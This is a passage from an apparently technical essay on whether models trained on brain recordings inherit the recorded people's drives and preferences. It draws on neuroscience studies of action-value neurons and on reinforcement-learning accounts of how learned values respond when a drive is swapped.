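1 / (1 + e^(−β(Q_left − Q_right))),

where β determines how strongly the difference in value affects the choice. If β is 2.5 and the values are 0.9 and 0.5, the rat goes left about 73% of the time.

Researchers find the α and β that best fit an animal's choices, use them to calculate the value of each action on every trial, and look for neurons whose firing correlates with exactly one action's value. Studies of this kind had classified 10 to 40% of striatal neurons as action-value neurons, and the idea that striatal neurons represent action values became widely accepted.

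Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, argued that the standard test for action-value neurons would find them almost anywhere. They simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted randomly and tested them against action values from unrelated simulated sessions. The test classified 42% of them as action-value neurons, though fewer than 10% should have passed by chance. Real neurons with no connection to the task also passed, including 36% of those sampled from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% of those from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats.

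The cause is the same drift that made Allen and colleagues' 35% look doubtful. Action values change slowly as an animal learns, and firing rates change slowly for many reasons. Over a couple of hundred trials, the two will often rise and fall together by chance. The standard test treats every trial as independent evidence, so it greatly overstates the significance of the match. Longer experiments don't help, because the test also counts each added trial as independent evidence, which raises the apparent significance further.

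Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed a stricter test, in which a neuron's activity has to match the action values of its own session better than those of other sessions. When they applied it to earlier recordings from the rat nucleus accumbens and a neighbouring region, the share of neurons classified as action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%.

They also raised a problem that correcting for drift cannot solve. An animal can learn to prefer the left without storing how good either side is. It needs only one number, its tendency to go left, which increases when going left is rewarded and decreases when it isn't. This tendency, called a *policy*, correlates with the action values a researcher would calculate from the same choices. In simulations, 38% of neurons that encoded only the policy were misclassified as action-value neurons.

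Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, replied by reanalysing their own recordings from 27 rats. They pointed out that the stricter test can be too strict, because sessions with similar reward schedules produce similar action values, so a neuron that does encode action value may match the wrong session nearly as well as its own. They still found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in the striatum, orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus, although in the dorsolateral striatum the number was not significant in any test that accounts for drift. Many of the neurons also followed the sum of the two action values. Policy depends on the difference between those values, so these neurons were not only tracking a tendency to go left.

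More recently, Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), in *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, had mice turn a wheel left or right for a chance to receive one second of dopamine stimulation, announced by a sound. In a test that allowed for drift, 20.2% of 5,109 striatal neurons followed action values. The proportion was highest in the middle section of the upper striatum, at 27.3%, and only 13.6% in the nucleus accumbens, although the stimulated dopamine neurons mainly connect there. The mice worked more for the sound than for the stimulation, so value had spread from the reward signal to the sound that predicted it.

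This largely answers the objection about drift, but not the one about policy, since models without action values fitted the mice's choices equally well. The difference between a policy and action values hardly matters for the premise, because a tendency to go left built up by years of reward is as much a trace of motivation as a stored estimate of the value of going left. It will matter more for how quickly a new drive replaces old preferences.

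Like the mice in the arena, these adult mice learned to value something because of an artificial reward signal, but this time the researchers could see corresponding activity in the striatum. However, motivation can differ from expected value. In *Separate Populations of Neurons in Ventral Striatum Encode Value and Motivation*, Bissonette, Burton and colleagues (2013) independently varied the size of a reward and the threat of punishment for errors. Some neurons tracked the expected reward and others tracked how motivated the rats were, so a model fitted to one group could miss the signal in the other.

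### Which regions carry the most

The premise holds in mice when individual cells are recorded. It holds less well in people, because brain scans detect some effects of hunger on responses to food but little of the hunger itself. No study has measured every region on a common scale, so the order of regions below is a judgement that relies heavily on rodent data.

1. The hypothalamus and midbrain come first. Richman and colleagues found that these regions carried more information about a mouse's next choice than the cortex did. The pattern extends to social drives. Hashikawa, Hashikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression*, describe cells that fire faster once an intruder enters a male mouse's cage and can stay active for minutes after it has gone, while the mouse is still quicker to attack.

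2. The striatum is second, mainly because of learned value. In Pan-Vazquez and colleagues' mice, its middle section had a larger share of action-value neurons than any cortical area they compared it with. Immediate need is harder to read there, if the dopamine measurements are a guide.

3. The insular and orbitofrontal areas are the strongest candidates within the cortex. Both respond to hunger in people, both respond to thirst in mice, and the insula also carries information about the state of the body.

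4. The medial prefrontal and cingulate areas follow. They carry learned value in rats and appear in human scans of hunger and thirst, but the medial prefrontal cortex seems to respond less to an artificial drive.

5. Motor cortex carries motivation mixed with a great deal of movement. Most of the task-related neurons that Allen and colleagues found in its primary area followed behaviour, and Pan-Vazquez and colleagues could tell from motor cortex which way a mouse was turning the wheel better than they could tell what the turn was worth.

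6. Early sensory areas come last. Thirst does alter their background activity, but they mostly represent what is in front of the animal, whether or not it wants it. The visual cortex belongs here, and it is the region that the best existing models cover.

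## What a model trained to predict recordings takes over

A cortical model that runs a simulated body would act on its own predictions, whereas the nurse predicts a patient's thirst without sharing it. The model's builders would feed each predicted pattern of activity back in as the starting point for the next, and turn the predicted activity of motor areas into movement, so the body would reach for the glass when the model predicted that reach. The objection that prediction isn't desire therefore doesn't refute the pessimist's second premise, that a model trained on recordings takes over the motivation in them. How much motivation the model takes over depends largely on whether the drive changed during the recordings.

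### Thirst as a hidden cause

Write *a* for the next pattern of cortical activity, *h* for the history so far (all earlier activity and stimuli) and *d* for the state of the drive, such as thirsty or sated. In the brain, *a* depends on both *h* and *d*. If the model receives only *h*, the best prediction it can make is

P(a | h) = Σ_d P(a | h, d) × P(d | h).

The first factor on the right describes how the cortex behaves in each drive state, and the second is the probability of that state given the history. A network doesn't have to contain the two factors as separate parts, but it can't predict better than one that does.

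If every subject was thirsty in every recording, the network learns how a thirsty cortex behaves as if cortex always behaved that way. It has no information about how cortex behaves without thirst, so a drive module would have no separate thirst variable to reduce. The same problem may apply to many human drives, because volunteers usually arrive at the scanner fed, safe and willing to cooperate.

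Now suppose thirst varied between recordings but nobody recorded it. A subject licks a spout after a tone with probability 0.9 when thirsty and 0.1 when sated, and is thirsty in 80% of recordings. Before any trials are observed, the best prediction is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, which matches neither state. After one lick, the probability of thirst rises to 0.72/0.74, or about 0.97, and the predicted probability of another lick rises to about 0.88. After one omission, the probability of thirst falls to 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31, and the prediction falls to about 0.35. A network that learned only the average would predict 0.74 every time and make larger errors. Training therefore pushes the network to track thirst through the subject's earlier licks and omissions.

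If such a model generates behaviour, its first lick happens by chance but counts as evidence that it is thirsty. This makes a second lick more likely, and each further lick adds to the evidence. With ideal predictions, about 80% of runs would settle into licking nine times out of ten and the rest into licking one time in ten, as in the recordings. The model has learned to continue a motivational state but has no source for it, because it has no blood that could become too concentrated and no cells to measure it. Thirst never changes within a session in this example, so no amount of simulated water would end the state.

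Real recordings often include the animal's change from thirsty to sated. Allen and colleagues' mice had typically drunk enough after a couple of hundred trials, and a model trained on whole sessions could learn that licking stops around then. This would be a crude form of satiety, based on the history of rewards rather than the water in a body. If a tube delivered water straight to the simulated stomach, the model would probably keep licking.

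Attaching a drive is much easier if the researchers measured thirst and supplied it to the network as an input. The predicted probability of a lick is then 0.9 or 0.1 depending on the input, whatever the subject did earlier, and a builder can connect a thirst module to that input. Wang and colleagues' mouse network already has something close to such an input for alertness, but nobody could train one for a drive that no recorded subject has ever had. Without a thirst input, the network infers thirst from earlier behavior, and the module's signal has to outweigh that evidence. Each lick multiplies the odds of thirst by nine, so after five in a row they exceed 200,000 to 1, and a weak satiety signal would barely change them. The builder would have to find where the network represents thirst and overwrite it. That may be feasible, since Allen and colleagues found a direction in the activity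 of real neurons that distinguished thirsty animals from sated ones, and the same analysis would work on artificial neurons.

### Four things that could stay behind

*Residual motivation* means the recorded people's preferences, habits and motivational states that persist in a model trained on their brain activity.

If the recorded person missed lunch before a session, a model started from that session's activity may continue that hunger. Of the things the model takes over, this is the easiest to remove, because the builder can start the model from different earlier activity.

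Her stable preferences are harder to remove. She picks rye over white bread in every session, hungry or not. Her taste for rye is as constant in the recordings as the position of the shop, and nothing in training marks it as something she wants. Recording many people helps with tastes that differ between them, but not with preferences that all the volunteers share. The formula above also applies if *d* stands for the person instead of the drive, so a network trained on people who prefer rye and people who prefer white bread can learn that this taste varies.

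A habit can outlast the preference behind it. The woman may turn left at the corner even when the bakery is closed, because she has turned left there for years. The model learns this habit as one more regularity, and lowering the value of bread would not necessarily change it.

Her drives also determined what she experienced. She knows dozens of bakeries and no chess openings, so a model of her cortex would represent loaves in fine detail and chess positions poorly. This knowledge is no longer a motive, and disconnecting or replacing a drive would not change it. The model would have little knowledge useful for a new drive to win at chess, but a great deal useful for a drive to avoid bread. A failure here would probably be one of knowledge fit, rather than the failure of value fit that her preferences and habits could cause.

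### Why motive and knowledge are hard to separate

A builder might hope to extract what the recorded people wanted, discard it, and keep what they knew. The first step could use *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises the set of rewards for which a given way of behaving is optimal. That set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, since every way of behaving then earns the same reward.

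Less trivial rewards are just as hard to rule out. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, no amount of behavioural data from a single environment can distinguish a reward r from

r′ = r + γΦ(next situation) − Φ(present situation),

where γ is the weight on the future and Φ can be any number attached to each situation. Take γ as 1, and let Φ be 1 inside the bakery and 0 elsewhere. If the woman gets a reward of 1 for eating a roll and nothing for anything else, r′ gives her 1 for walking in, 0 for eating, and −1 for walking out with nothing. Both rewards add up to the same total on every route, so a woman who likes rolls and a woman who likes being in shops would behave identically. But a module that abolished the reward for eating would change only the first woman's behaviour.

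New surroundings can help distinguish between such explanations. If the bakery opened a back door and leaving through it carried no penalty, the woman who likes being in shops could walk in at the front and out at the back all afternoon. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that behaviour in sufficiently different environments is enough to infer a reward that works in new ones, even if the exact reward remains uncertain. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) describe every reward compatible with the behaviour of agents whose choices include a specific kind of randomness. These results make the ambiguity manageable, provided the data include the relevant circumstances. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, warns that an apparent preference for staying at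 home may reflect childcare that the data leave out. An unrecorded drive such as hunger could mislead in the same way, making someone who passes the bakery after a heavy dinner appear to dislike bread.

People also make mistakes, which makes it even harder to infer what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward R and a *planner* p, which contains all of the person's rationality and biases and turns the reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward, there is some planner that would turn that reward into that behaviour. The woman walking to the bakery might want nothing, she might want at every moment to do exactly what she is doing, or she might want the opposite and always choose the worst available action. Unlike the ambiguity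 about shops and rolls, this one can remain no matter how many settings the observer sees her in.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the absurd ones, which are about as short as a description of the behaviour itself. They expect an account of someone's real desires and biases to be longer. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward in a sensible account also produces an account of almost the same length that predicts the same behaviour. They conclude that the observer has to add assumptions about what people want or which of their actions are mistakes, and that these assumptions can't come from observation alone.

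The claim that the sensible account is longer seems weaker than the rest of the argument. Physicists could also write a "law" that merely lists every event, yet few of them worry that it would be simpler than the real laws. Likewise, the sensible account of a person might be the shortest way to produce the person's behaviour. Even then, the sign-reversed version would be only slightly longer, so simplicity would give weak grounds for deciding whether someone loves bread or hates it.

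A network trained on recordings doesn't have to solve this problem, because it can predict well by fitting p(R) as a whole, without containing anything that corresponds to R. Training favours some separation when a drive changes and other things stay the same, as when a mouse smells the same odour while thirsty and again after drinking its fill. It doesn't favour separating out the woman's taste for rye, because that taste is constant. Motive and knowledge can therefore sometimes be separated, but a builder may find nothing separate to remove for the most stable motives.

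### Whether neural data settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees only behaviour, and brain recordings might narrow the possibilities. *NeuRL* (2022) infers a subject's reward from behaviour and then trains a decoder to predict that reward from neural spikes. The decoder can be applied to new recordings, but its training labels were inferred from behaviour, so they have the same ambiguity.

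Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used neural data to check rewards inferred from behaviour. They divided the behaviour of mice exploring an arena with no explicit rewards into ten units, such as grooming and sniffing, and inferred from the order of these units how rewarding each transition was. They then compared the inferred rewards with dopamine measurements from the striatum, which their method had not used. The correlation was about 0.3, a real but weak link. The inferred rewards also had a skewed distribution like that of dopamine, but Wu and colleagues had chosen a skewed family of distributions because dopamine was known to have that shape. They do not claim to recover a unique true reward.

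Mineault and colleagues suggest working backwards from dopamine itself. In the standard theory, dopamine neurons signal a prediction error,

δ = r + γV(next situation) − V(present situation),

where V is the reward a person expects from a situation onwards. If researchers knew δ and V, they could solve for r. However, this equation has the same form as the one for r′, with V in place of Φ. If the woman comes across a familiar bakery unexpectedly, δ is 1 when she walks in, 0 when she eats the roll she expected, and −1 if she leaves with nothing. Her dopamine would fit a love of shops just as well as a love of rolls. Recordings of her very first visit would separate the two, because she would expect nothing yet and the burst would come with the roll. Recordings of adults mostly arrive too late for that.

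Mineault and colleagues add that real dopamine signals differ between cells, depend on internal state and change over time. They think combining behaviour with brain data could ease the ambiguity, but report that few researchers have tried. Cortical recordings have a similar weakness. In one study they describe, a network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting the brain responses of English speakers listening to podcasts. The listeners knew only English, so their brains were almost certainly not translating.

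Intervening on the brain can reveal more about drives than recording alone. When researchers stimulate thirst neurons and a mouse that has drunk its fill goes back to work for water, they can reasonably call that signal a drive. This is one of the extra assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann ask for, and it comes from biology. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that brain models in general need such experiments, because passive recordings often can't determine a model's parameters uniquely. But the cells to stimulate are mostly outside the cortex, and few people will have electrodes there.

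### Plasticity and the slow processes

Dopamine strengthened connections in the woman's brain at the bakery according to rules that determine which connections change, by how much, and how long they remain open to change. A drive comes to influence behaviour partly through these rules. A network fitted to recordings of an adult's brain contains the results of this learning, but not necessarily the rules. The network's training procedure can't replace them, because it adjusts connections to improve predictions, not to obtain more bread.

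A builder who attaches a module that sends reward signals also has to supply a learning rule, because nothing in the fitted network specifies how its connections should respond to those signals. The network may be able to imitate learning over short stretches. If its training data include rats finding out which of two sides gives more reward, it can learn to predict more leftward choices after rewards on the left. But the imitation lasts only while those trials remain in the history the network receives or in its ongoing activity.

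In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen judges that researchers have some grasp of what happens in a neuron within a second but know little about processes that take longer than five seconds, which he considers necessary for thinking. He expects people who emulate brains to fill in the missing details by trial and error. Many of those details would then come from a process quite unlike a human childhood, and he sees a risk that the resulting mind would have distorted values.

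Byrnes's example of a slow process is conditioned taste aversion, in which an animal eats something, feels sick hours later and then avoids the taste. Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015), in *A molecular mechanism underlying gustatory memory trace for an association in the insular cortex*, gave rats a sweet drink they had never tasted and injected them with a salt that causes nausea 1 to 20 hours later. The rats developed an aversion after gaps of up to 8 hours, but not after 20. The new taste activated an enzyme in the insular cortex for about three hours. Blocking the enzyme 25 minutes after the drink weakened the aversion, even when the nausea came at five hours. Blocking it at four hours had no effect. The enzyme seems to start the longer memory but not maintain it, and the study does not identify what does.

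More recent work suggests that little of this memory is visible in firing. In *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback* (2025), Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues recorded from the central amygdala, a region below the cortex, while mice drank grape Kool-Aid for the first time. About a third of the neurons responded, and almost all of these became much less active once the drinking stopped. Half an hour later the researchers induced malaise, which selectively reactivated the neurons that had responded to the flavour. Something must have marked those neurons in the meantime. Zimmerman and colleagues suspect a biochemical trace, because new flavours strongly activated another enzyme there and familiar ones hardly did. They measured that activation over tens of seconds, so it is still a hypothesis that its effects last half an hour.

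OmniMouse's best predictions used the preceding second of activity. A model with such a short history couldn't connect nausea with lunch, even if its predictions for the next second were perfect. If a builder added a nausea module, it would punish whatever the model was doing when the signal arrived, such as talking to a friend. The module could instead keep its own record of recent meals and apply the punishment to the right memory. But the builder would first have to know about the problem, and a test on held-out recordings a few minutes long would not reveal it.

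### The case for functional distillation

Supporters of *functional distillation* would say that most of this detail doesn't need copying. They argue that enough varied outputs from known inputs indirectly encode the structure of the system that produced them, and that a flexible network can recover the part that matters. Networks trained on pictures with human captions already capture some of human vision in this way. For a mouse, the proposal is to fill a laboratory with cameras and sensors, build an accurate simulation of the room and the animal's body, and train a network until the simulated mouse behaves like the real one. The network would have to avoid a flavour tasted three hours before sickness but not one tasted twenty hours before, and it wouldn't need to contain the insular enzyme to do so.

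Zanichelli and colleagues' distinction between simulation and emulation supports the opposite conclusion. They define a *simulation* as matching a system's outputs, while an *emulation* also reproduces the internal causes at some chosen level of detail. They compare a simulation to a language model trained on someone's diary, which can imitate the diarist's style and opinions but will probably invent a childhood memory if asked about one the diary leaves out. The analogy somewhat understates what distillation can capture, because a diary contains far less information than years of brain activity and behaviour. But a cortical model might make a similar error, responding to extreme thirst in a way that seems plausible but that no human brain would.

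More data of the same kind won't necessarily help. For example, more recordings of thirsty subjects wouldn't add information about satiety. Distillation needs recordings from varied conditions, including fasting, illness, loneliness and learning that lasts for days. Researchers can arrange much of this for a mouse, but with people they would have to rely mainly on what volunteers happen to experience, or agree to, while being recorded. Functional distillation therefore looks much more plausible for a mouse than for a person.

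If it did succeed for a person, the network would need some working equivalent of the hypothalamus to reproduce hunger across a whole life, even if nobody had recorded the hypothalamus. It would get hungry when its simulated body ran short of food, and stop being hungry when it had eaten. The builder could then no longer add a module to fill in for missing hunger, and would have to find the old drive and switch it off before a new one could take over.

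## The mathematics of learned values when the reward changes

When a builder swaps one drive for another, how long the old preferences last depends on whether the cortical model has stored how good each action is, what usually follows it, or how each step leads to the next.

The simplest way to write down such a swap is to treat each drive as a weight. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, define the reward for an outcome o as

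r(o) = Σ_i m_i f_i(o),

where f_i(o) is the amount of feature i in the outcome (how much sugar it contains, say), m_i is the current strength of the drive for that feature, and Σ_i adds up the products for all the features. A new drive module changes the weights but not the features, because a sweet contains the same sugar whoever eats it.

Suppose an agent, a program that learns from reward, starts each day at a fork. Path A leads to a café, where it can sit with friends or eat a sweet, but not both. Path B leads to a kiosk, where it gets half a sweet. Each outcome has a social feature and a sugar feature, in that order, so company is (1, 0), a sweet is (0, 1) and half a sweet is (0, 0.5). The old weights are (1, 0.4), which make company worth 1, a sweet 0.4 and half a sweet 0.2, and the agent learns to take A and sit with its friends. Then the builder changes the weights to (0.1, 1), which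 makes company worth 0.1, a sweet 1 and half a sweet 0.5. The agent would now do best to take A and eat the sweet.

### Cached values, successor representations and plans

A *cached value* is a stored number for how good an action is, and it changes only through further learning:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here s is the agent's situation, a is the action it takes, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation and a′ is the action it takes there. This is the rule for the rat choosing between left and right, with the same learning rate α and an added term for later rewards. The weight on that term, γ, is 1 in this example, so later rewards count in full.

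The drive weights helped determine r on each past day, but Q stores only the result. At the fork, the agent has stored 1 for A and 0.2 for B, and in the café it has stored 1 for company and 0.4 for the sweet. These numbers stay the same when the weights change, so the agent still takes A, sits with its friends and gets a reward of 0.1.

The *successor representation* stores what tends to follow an action and leaves the question of worth until the moment of choice. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, describe it for an agent that predicts which places it will visit. For outcomes, the same idea gives

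M(s, a, o) = E_π[Σ_t γ^t I(o_t = o)]

Q(s, a) = Σ_o M(s, a, o) r(o).

The agent's policy, π, is the way it has been behaving. E_π is an average over the futures that would follow if the agent took action a and then kept behaving that way. The outcome at step t is o_t, and I is 1 when that outcome is o and 0 otherwise. When γ is 1, M is the expected number of times each outcome occurs.

New weights change r(o) immediately, so this agent now values company at only 0.1. But it has always chosen company in the café, so its M for path A contains one helping of company and no sweets. It therefore values A at 0.1 and B at 0.5, takes B, and gets half a sweet.

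A planner works out values when it needs them, from what it knows about single steps:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q(s′, a′).

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and r(s, a) is the reward for that step alone. The key term, max_a′, selects the best action available in the next situation, whatever the agent used to do there. The café is now worth 1 because it offers a sweet, so the planner takes A, eats the sweet and gets a reward of 1.

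| How the agent values the first step | Value of A | Value of B | What it does | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached values | 1 | 0.2 | A, then company | 0.1 |
| Successor representation | 0.1 | 0.5 | B | 0.5 |
| Planning | 1 | 0.5 | A, then a sweet | 1 |

Planning six steps ahead with ten options at each step means considering a million sequences, whereas a cached value is available at once. In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) think this trade-off is a good reason for a brain to use both planning and cached values, and point out that the two can disagree. A model trained on such a brain might therefore follow a new drive immediately in some of its behaviour and only slowly in the rest.

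### How long the old values last

The cached agent does eventually recover. Each time it chooses company it expects more than it gets, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the stored value closes a tenth of the gap. After n disappointing choices the value of company is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9^n.

The stored value of company has to fall below 0.4, the stored value of the sweet. It is about 0.414 after ten choices and 0.382 after eleven, so the agent chooses company 11 times before it prefers the sweet. The stored value of path A falls more slowly, to about 0.73, because it lags behind the value of the café. The agent therefore keeps going to the café, tries the sweet on the twelfth day, and gets the best outcome.

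The successor agent did better on the first day, but it may go on eating half-sweets indefinitely. It has no reason to enter the café, so it never finds out that it would now choose differently there. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* notes that people also have difficulty when a change in rewards requires them to change a habit further along the path.

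A builder can shorten the cached agent's delay by raising the learning rate. At 0.5, two disappointments are enough, though every other stored value would also change more with each lucky or unlucky day. A higher learning rate doesn't help if the old drives gave the sweet no value. With an old sugar weight of 0, the stored value of the sweet is 0, while the value of company falls towards 0.1 but never below it. The agent would never try the sweet unless it sometimes acted at random. Cached values therefore adapt less easily to a drive that is new to the brain than to a familiar drive that has become stronger.

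Russek and colleagues' remedy is for the successor agent to replay remembered steps between decisions. It updates M as if it had followed each step with the best action under the new rewards, rather than the one it actually took. In their simulation, an agent replayed 10,000 randomly chosen memories of a maze and could then go straight to a newly valuable spot that its old habits led away from. At the fork, six replays of path A at a learning rate of 0.1 would raise A's value above B's without another visit to the café. Replay should be easy to implement in software, provided the cortical model can accurately recall or simulate options that the recorded people seldom chose.

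### A separate cache for each drive

Millidge and colleagues propose a cheaper way for a brain to adapt to its needs. Their agent keeps one cached value per feature, V_i, and trains each with its own prediction error:

δ_i = f_i + γV_i(s′) − V_i(s).

To choose, the agent sums the cached values for each drive, weighted by the drive's current strength, V(s) = Σ_i m_i V_i(s). For ten drives and 1,000 situations, this requires 10,000 stored numbers, compared with a million for a table of how often each situation leads to every other. Evidence from the brain is limited so far. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey and found seven whose responses depended on whether the reward was juice or banana.

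Such an agent's weighted sum is correct only while the agent keeps behaving as it did when it learned, and new weights are a reason to behave differently. The claim by Millidge and colleagues that it can compute the optimal values for any new set of weights at once therefore seems too strong. At the fork, the agent's cache for company holds 1 for path A and its cache for sugar holds 0, so it values A at 0.1 and takes B, exactly as the successor agent does. In the demonstration by Millidge and colleagues, the agents had explored at random, which makes this problem smaller. If the agent at the fork had chosen company only half the time, it would value A at 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 and would go on to find the sweet. Values learned from someone with varied habits would thus adapt better than values learned from someone who always did the same thing.

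A refinement of the model poses a more worrying problem for attaching drives post hoc. Animals seem to learn less about a reward they don't currently need, so Millidge and colleagues multiply each prediction error, δ_i, by the strength of its drive, m_i. If a drive was at zero throughout someone's life, every update to its cache was also zero. Its cache will therefore be empty when a builder switches the drive on, even if the person encountered the relevant outcome every day.

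### A feature the model never encoded

The planner succeeded at the fork partly because it had the contents of each outcome and the new weights. Dayan and Berridge stress that a planner may not have this information. If it relies on remembered values instead, it can't recall a value it has never experienced. In the café, it would remember company as worth 1 and a sweet as worth 0.4, so it would sit with its friends. It would at least learn faster than the cached agent. If it replaced its remembered value of company with the latest one it experienced, it would choose the sweet after one disappointing day.

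Missing features are a harder problem. Suppose the new module also rewards magnetic fields, with a weight of 1, and there is a strong magnet beside the kiosk. Half a sweet at the kiosk now has features (0, 0.5, 1) and is worth 1.5, so B is the best choice. But people can't sense magnetic fields, so a planner using a model of human cortex has only the first two features. It calculates 1 for the café and 0.5 for the kiosk, so it goes to the café. Searching further ahead wouldn't help, because the missing term isn't in any of the sums. Separate caches have the same limit. Millidge and colleagues specify that recombining them gives correct values only for rewards that are weighted sums of the features the agent has learned about.

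Experience can partly make up for this. If the agent happened to visit the kiosk, the module would send a reward of 1.5, and the agent could store a high value for the kiosk without knowing what made it good. That works as long as the magnet stays there. If someone kept moving the magnet among a hundred identical kiosks, the stored values would always be out of date, and the agent would need a magnetic sensor and some way to represent its readings.

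### Need as a factor that rescales reward

In these examples the builder simply set the weights, whereas hunger changes by the hour. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, give one account of how a bodily state could act on values that an animal has already learned. *Incentive salience* is their term for the pull of a cue, such as the smell of a bakery, which they distinguish from both the pleasure of eating and the stored prediction of reward. They calculate the pull in one of two ways:

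Ṽ(s) = κr + γV(s′)

Ṽ(s) = r + log κ + γV(s′).

Here r is the learned reward that the cue immediately signals, V(s′) is the stored value of what comes afterwards, and κ is a positive number that depends on the body's state. When the body's state is the same as during learning, κ is 1 and both formulas reduce to the ordinary stored value. Deprivation raises κ and satiety lowers it. Each appetite has its own κ, so a lack of salt raises the value of salt cues without changing the value of sugar cues.

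Zhang and colleagues need the second formula because multiplying by a positive number can't make a negative reward positive. A very salty taste with a learned reward of −1 stays negative under the first formula however large κ becomes, but the second makes it positive once log κ exceeds 1. They rejected a negative κ because it would reverse the ranking of a whole family of tastes, making the most disliked one the favourite.

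This account predicts that a substituted drive will immediately change how the agent responds to things close at hand, without relearning. The swap at the fork corresponds to a κ of 0.1 for company and 2.5 for sugar. In the café, the pull of company drops from 1 to 0.1 and that of the sweet rises from 0.4 to 1. But at the fork, path A offers no immediate reward and the stored value of the café is still 1, so the agent goes there for the company and then takes the sweet once inside. If the café had run out of sweets, the agent would still go, and would get 0.1 instead of the 0.5 available at the kiosk. Old drives would therefore still influence where the system went, even though new drives controlled what it did with the things in front of it.

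The account also predicts that a drive will fail if it has no existing value to rescale. The first formula multiplies value by κ, so a value of zero stays zero. The second can add value to a neutral outcome, but only through cues that the brain has already linked to that outcome. A person who has often met an outcome without caring about it might have such links, but nobody has them for magnetic fields.

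### Need as distance from a set point

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the body instead. They describe its condition as a list of quantities, H = (h_1, h_2, …), such as blood sugar and temperature, each with an ideal level or *set point*, h_i*. Drive is the overall distance from the set points,

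D(H) = (Σ_i |h_i* − h_i|^n)^(1/k),

where n and k are constants that shape how distance turns into motivation (n is larger than k, and both are larger than 1). An outcome that changes the body by K then has the reward

r = D(H) − D(H + K).

If n = 4, k = 2 and sugar is the only need, an agent three units short that eats one-unit sweets gets rewards of 5, 3 and 1 for the first three. A fourth sweet takes it past the set point and gives a reward of −1. For the mice that pressed a lever to stimulate their own dopamine neurons, the reward did not shrink and turn negative in this way.

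For small outcomes, this reward is approximately a weighted sum of the changes in K, where each weight is the steepness of D in that direction. The drive weights in the café example can be seen as the values of these weights at one moment. The full formula also captures competition between needs, which fixed weights leave out. If the agent is also three units short of company, the first sweet brings a reward of about 2.9 instead of 5. A builder who added a strong new drive and couldn't satisfy it would weaken all the others, including any that keep the system safe.

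The formula also needs discounting. With γ at 1, the rewards along any path add up to the distance at the start minus the distance at the end, so two paths with the same start and end earn the same total, even if one swings dangerously far from the set points. Keramati and Gutkin prove that when later rewards count for less, collecting the most reward is equivalent to staying as close as possible to the set points over time.

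A builder could replace a drive by changing a set point or adding a new quantity to H, and the rewards would change at once. Whether behaviour also changed would depend on how the agent stored its values. In Keramati and Gutkin's basic version, the agent caches the value of each action in each state of the body, and it can learn what is good in a state only by being in it. A new drive would put the cortical model into states that no recorded person had been in. Their planning version predicts how an action will affect the body and calculates the reward from that, so it could respond immediately if its predictions were right.

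Those predictions have to be learned too. In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) simulate rats that judge a drink by its taste before it has had any effect on the body. The rat's estimate of that effect, K̂, and its value for the action, v, are updated separately:

K̂ ← K̂ + ε(K − K̂)

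v ← v + ε(r − v − cost).

Here ε is the learning rate, K is the drink's real effect, r is the reward calculated from K̂, and the cost is the effort of drinking. With a substituted drive, both numbers could be wrong at first. For example, a cortical model given a need for lithium would have the human sense of taste but no experience of which foods met the need. Even a correctly calculated reward would then be based on a bad estimate.

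Keramati and Gutkin's simulations suggest that a learner can find a set point without first wandering into danger. Their agent started 30 units from the set point, knew nothing, and never went more than 40 units away. This is partly because an agent with no preferences moves at random, so its chance of taking ten steps in a row in the harmful direction is about one in a thousand. A cortical model would already have preferences. If an old habit made it choose the harmful direction 90% of the time, and it learned nothing during those ten steps, the chance would be about 35%.

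Van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, show why the history of a need matters as well as its present level. They define motivation as the shortfall, m = S* − S, where S is the body's current level and S* the desired one, and derive the worth of a reward of size r as

U = mr − r²/2.

The same formula covers both craving and disgust. A salty drink with r = 0.5 is worth 0.875 to an animal with a shortfall of 2, and −0.025 to one with a shortfall of 0.2. In simulations, an agent that learned at several levels of need learned accurate estimates of r and r²/2, and could use them to calculate U for any level. An agent that learned at only one level had biased estimates, which led to errors when its need changed. If the recorded people were always well fed, their values for food might have the same bias. Joint developmental training would let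 the builder vary the new drive from the start.

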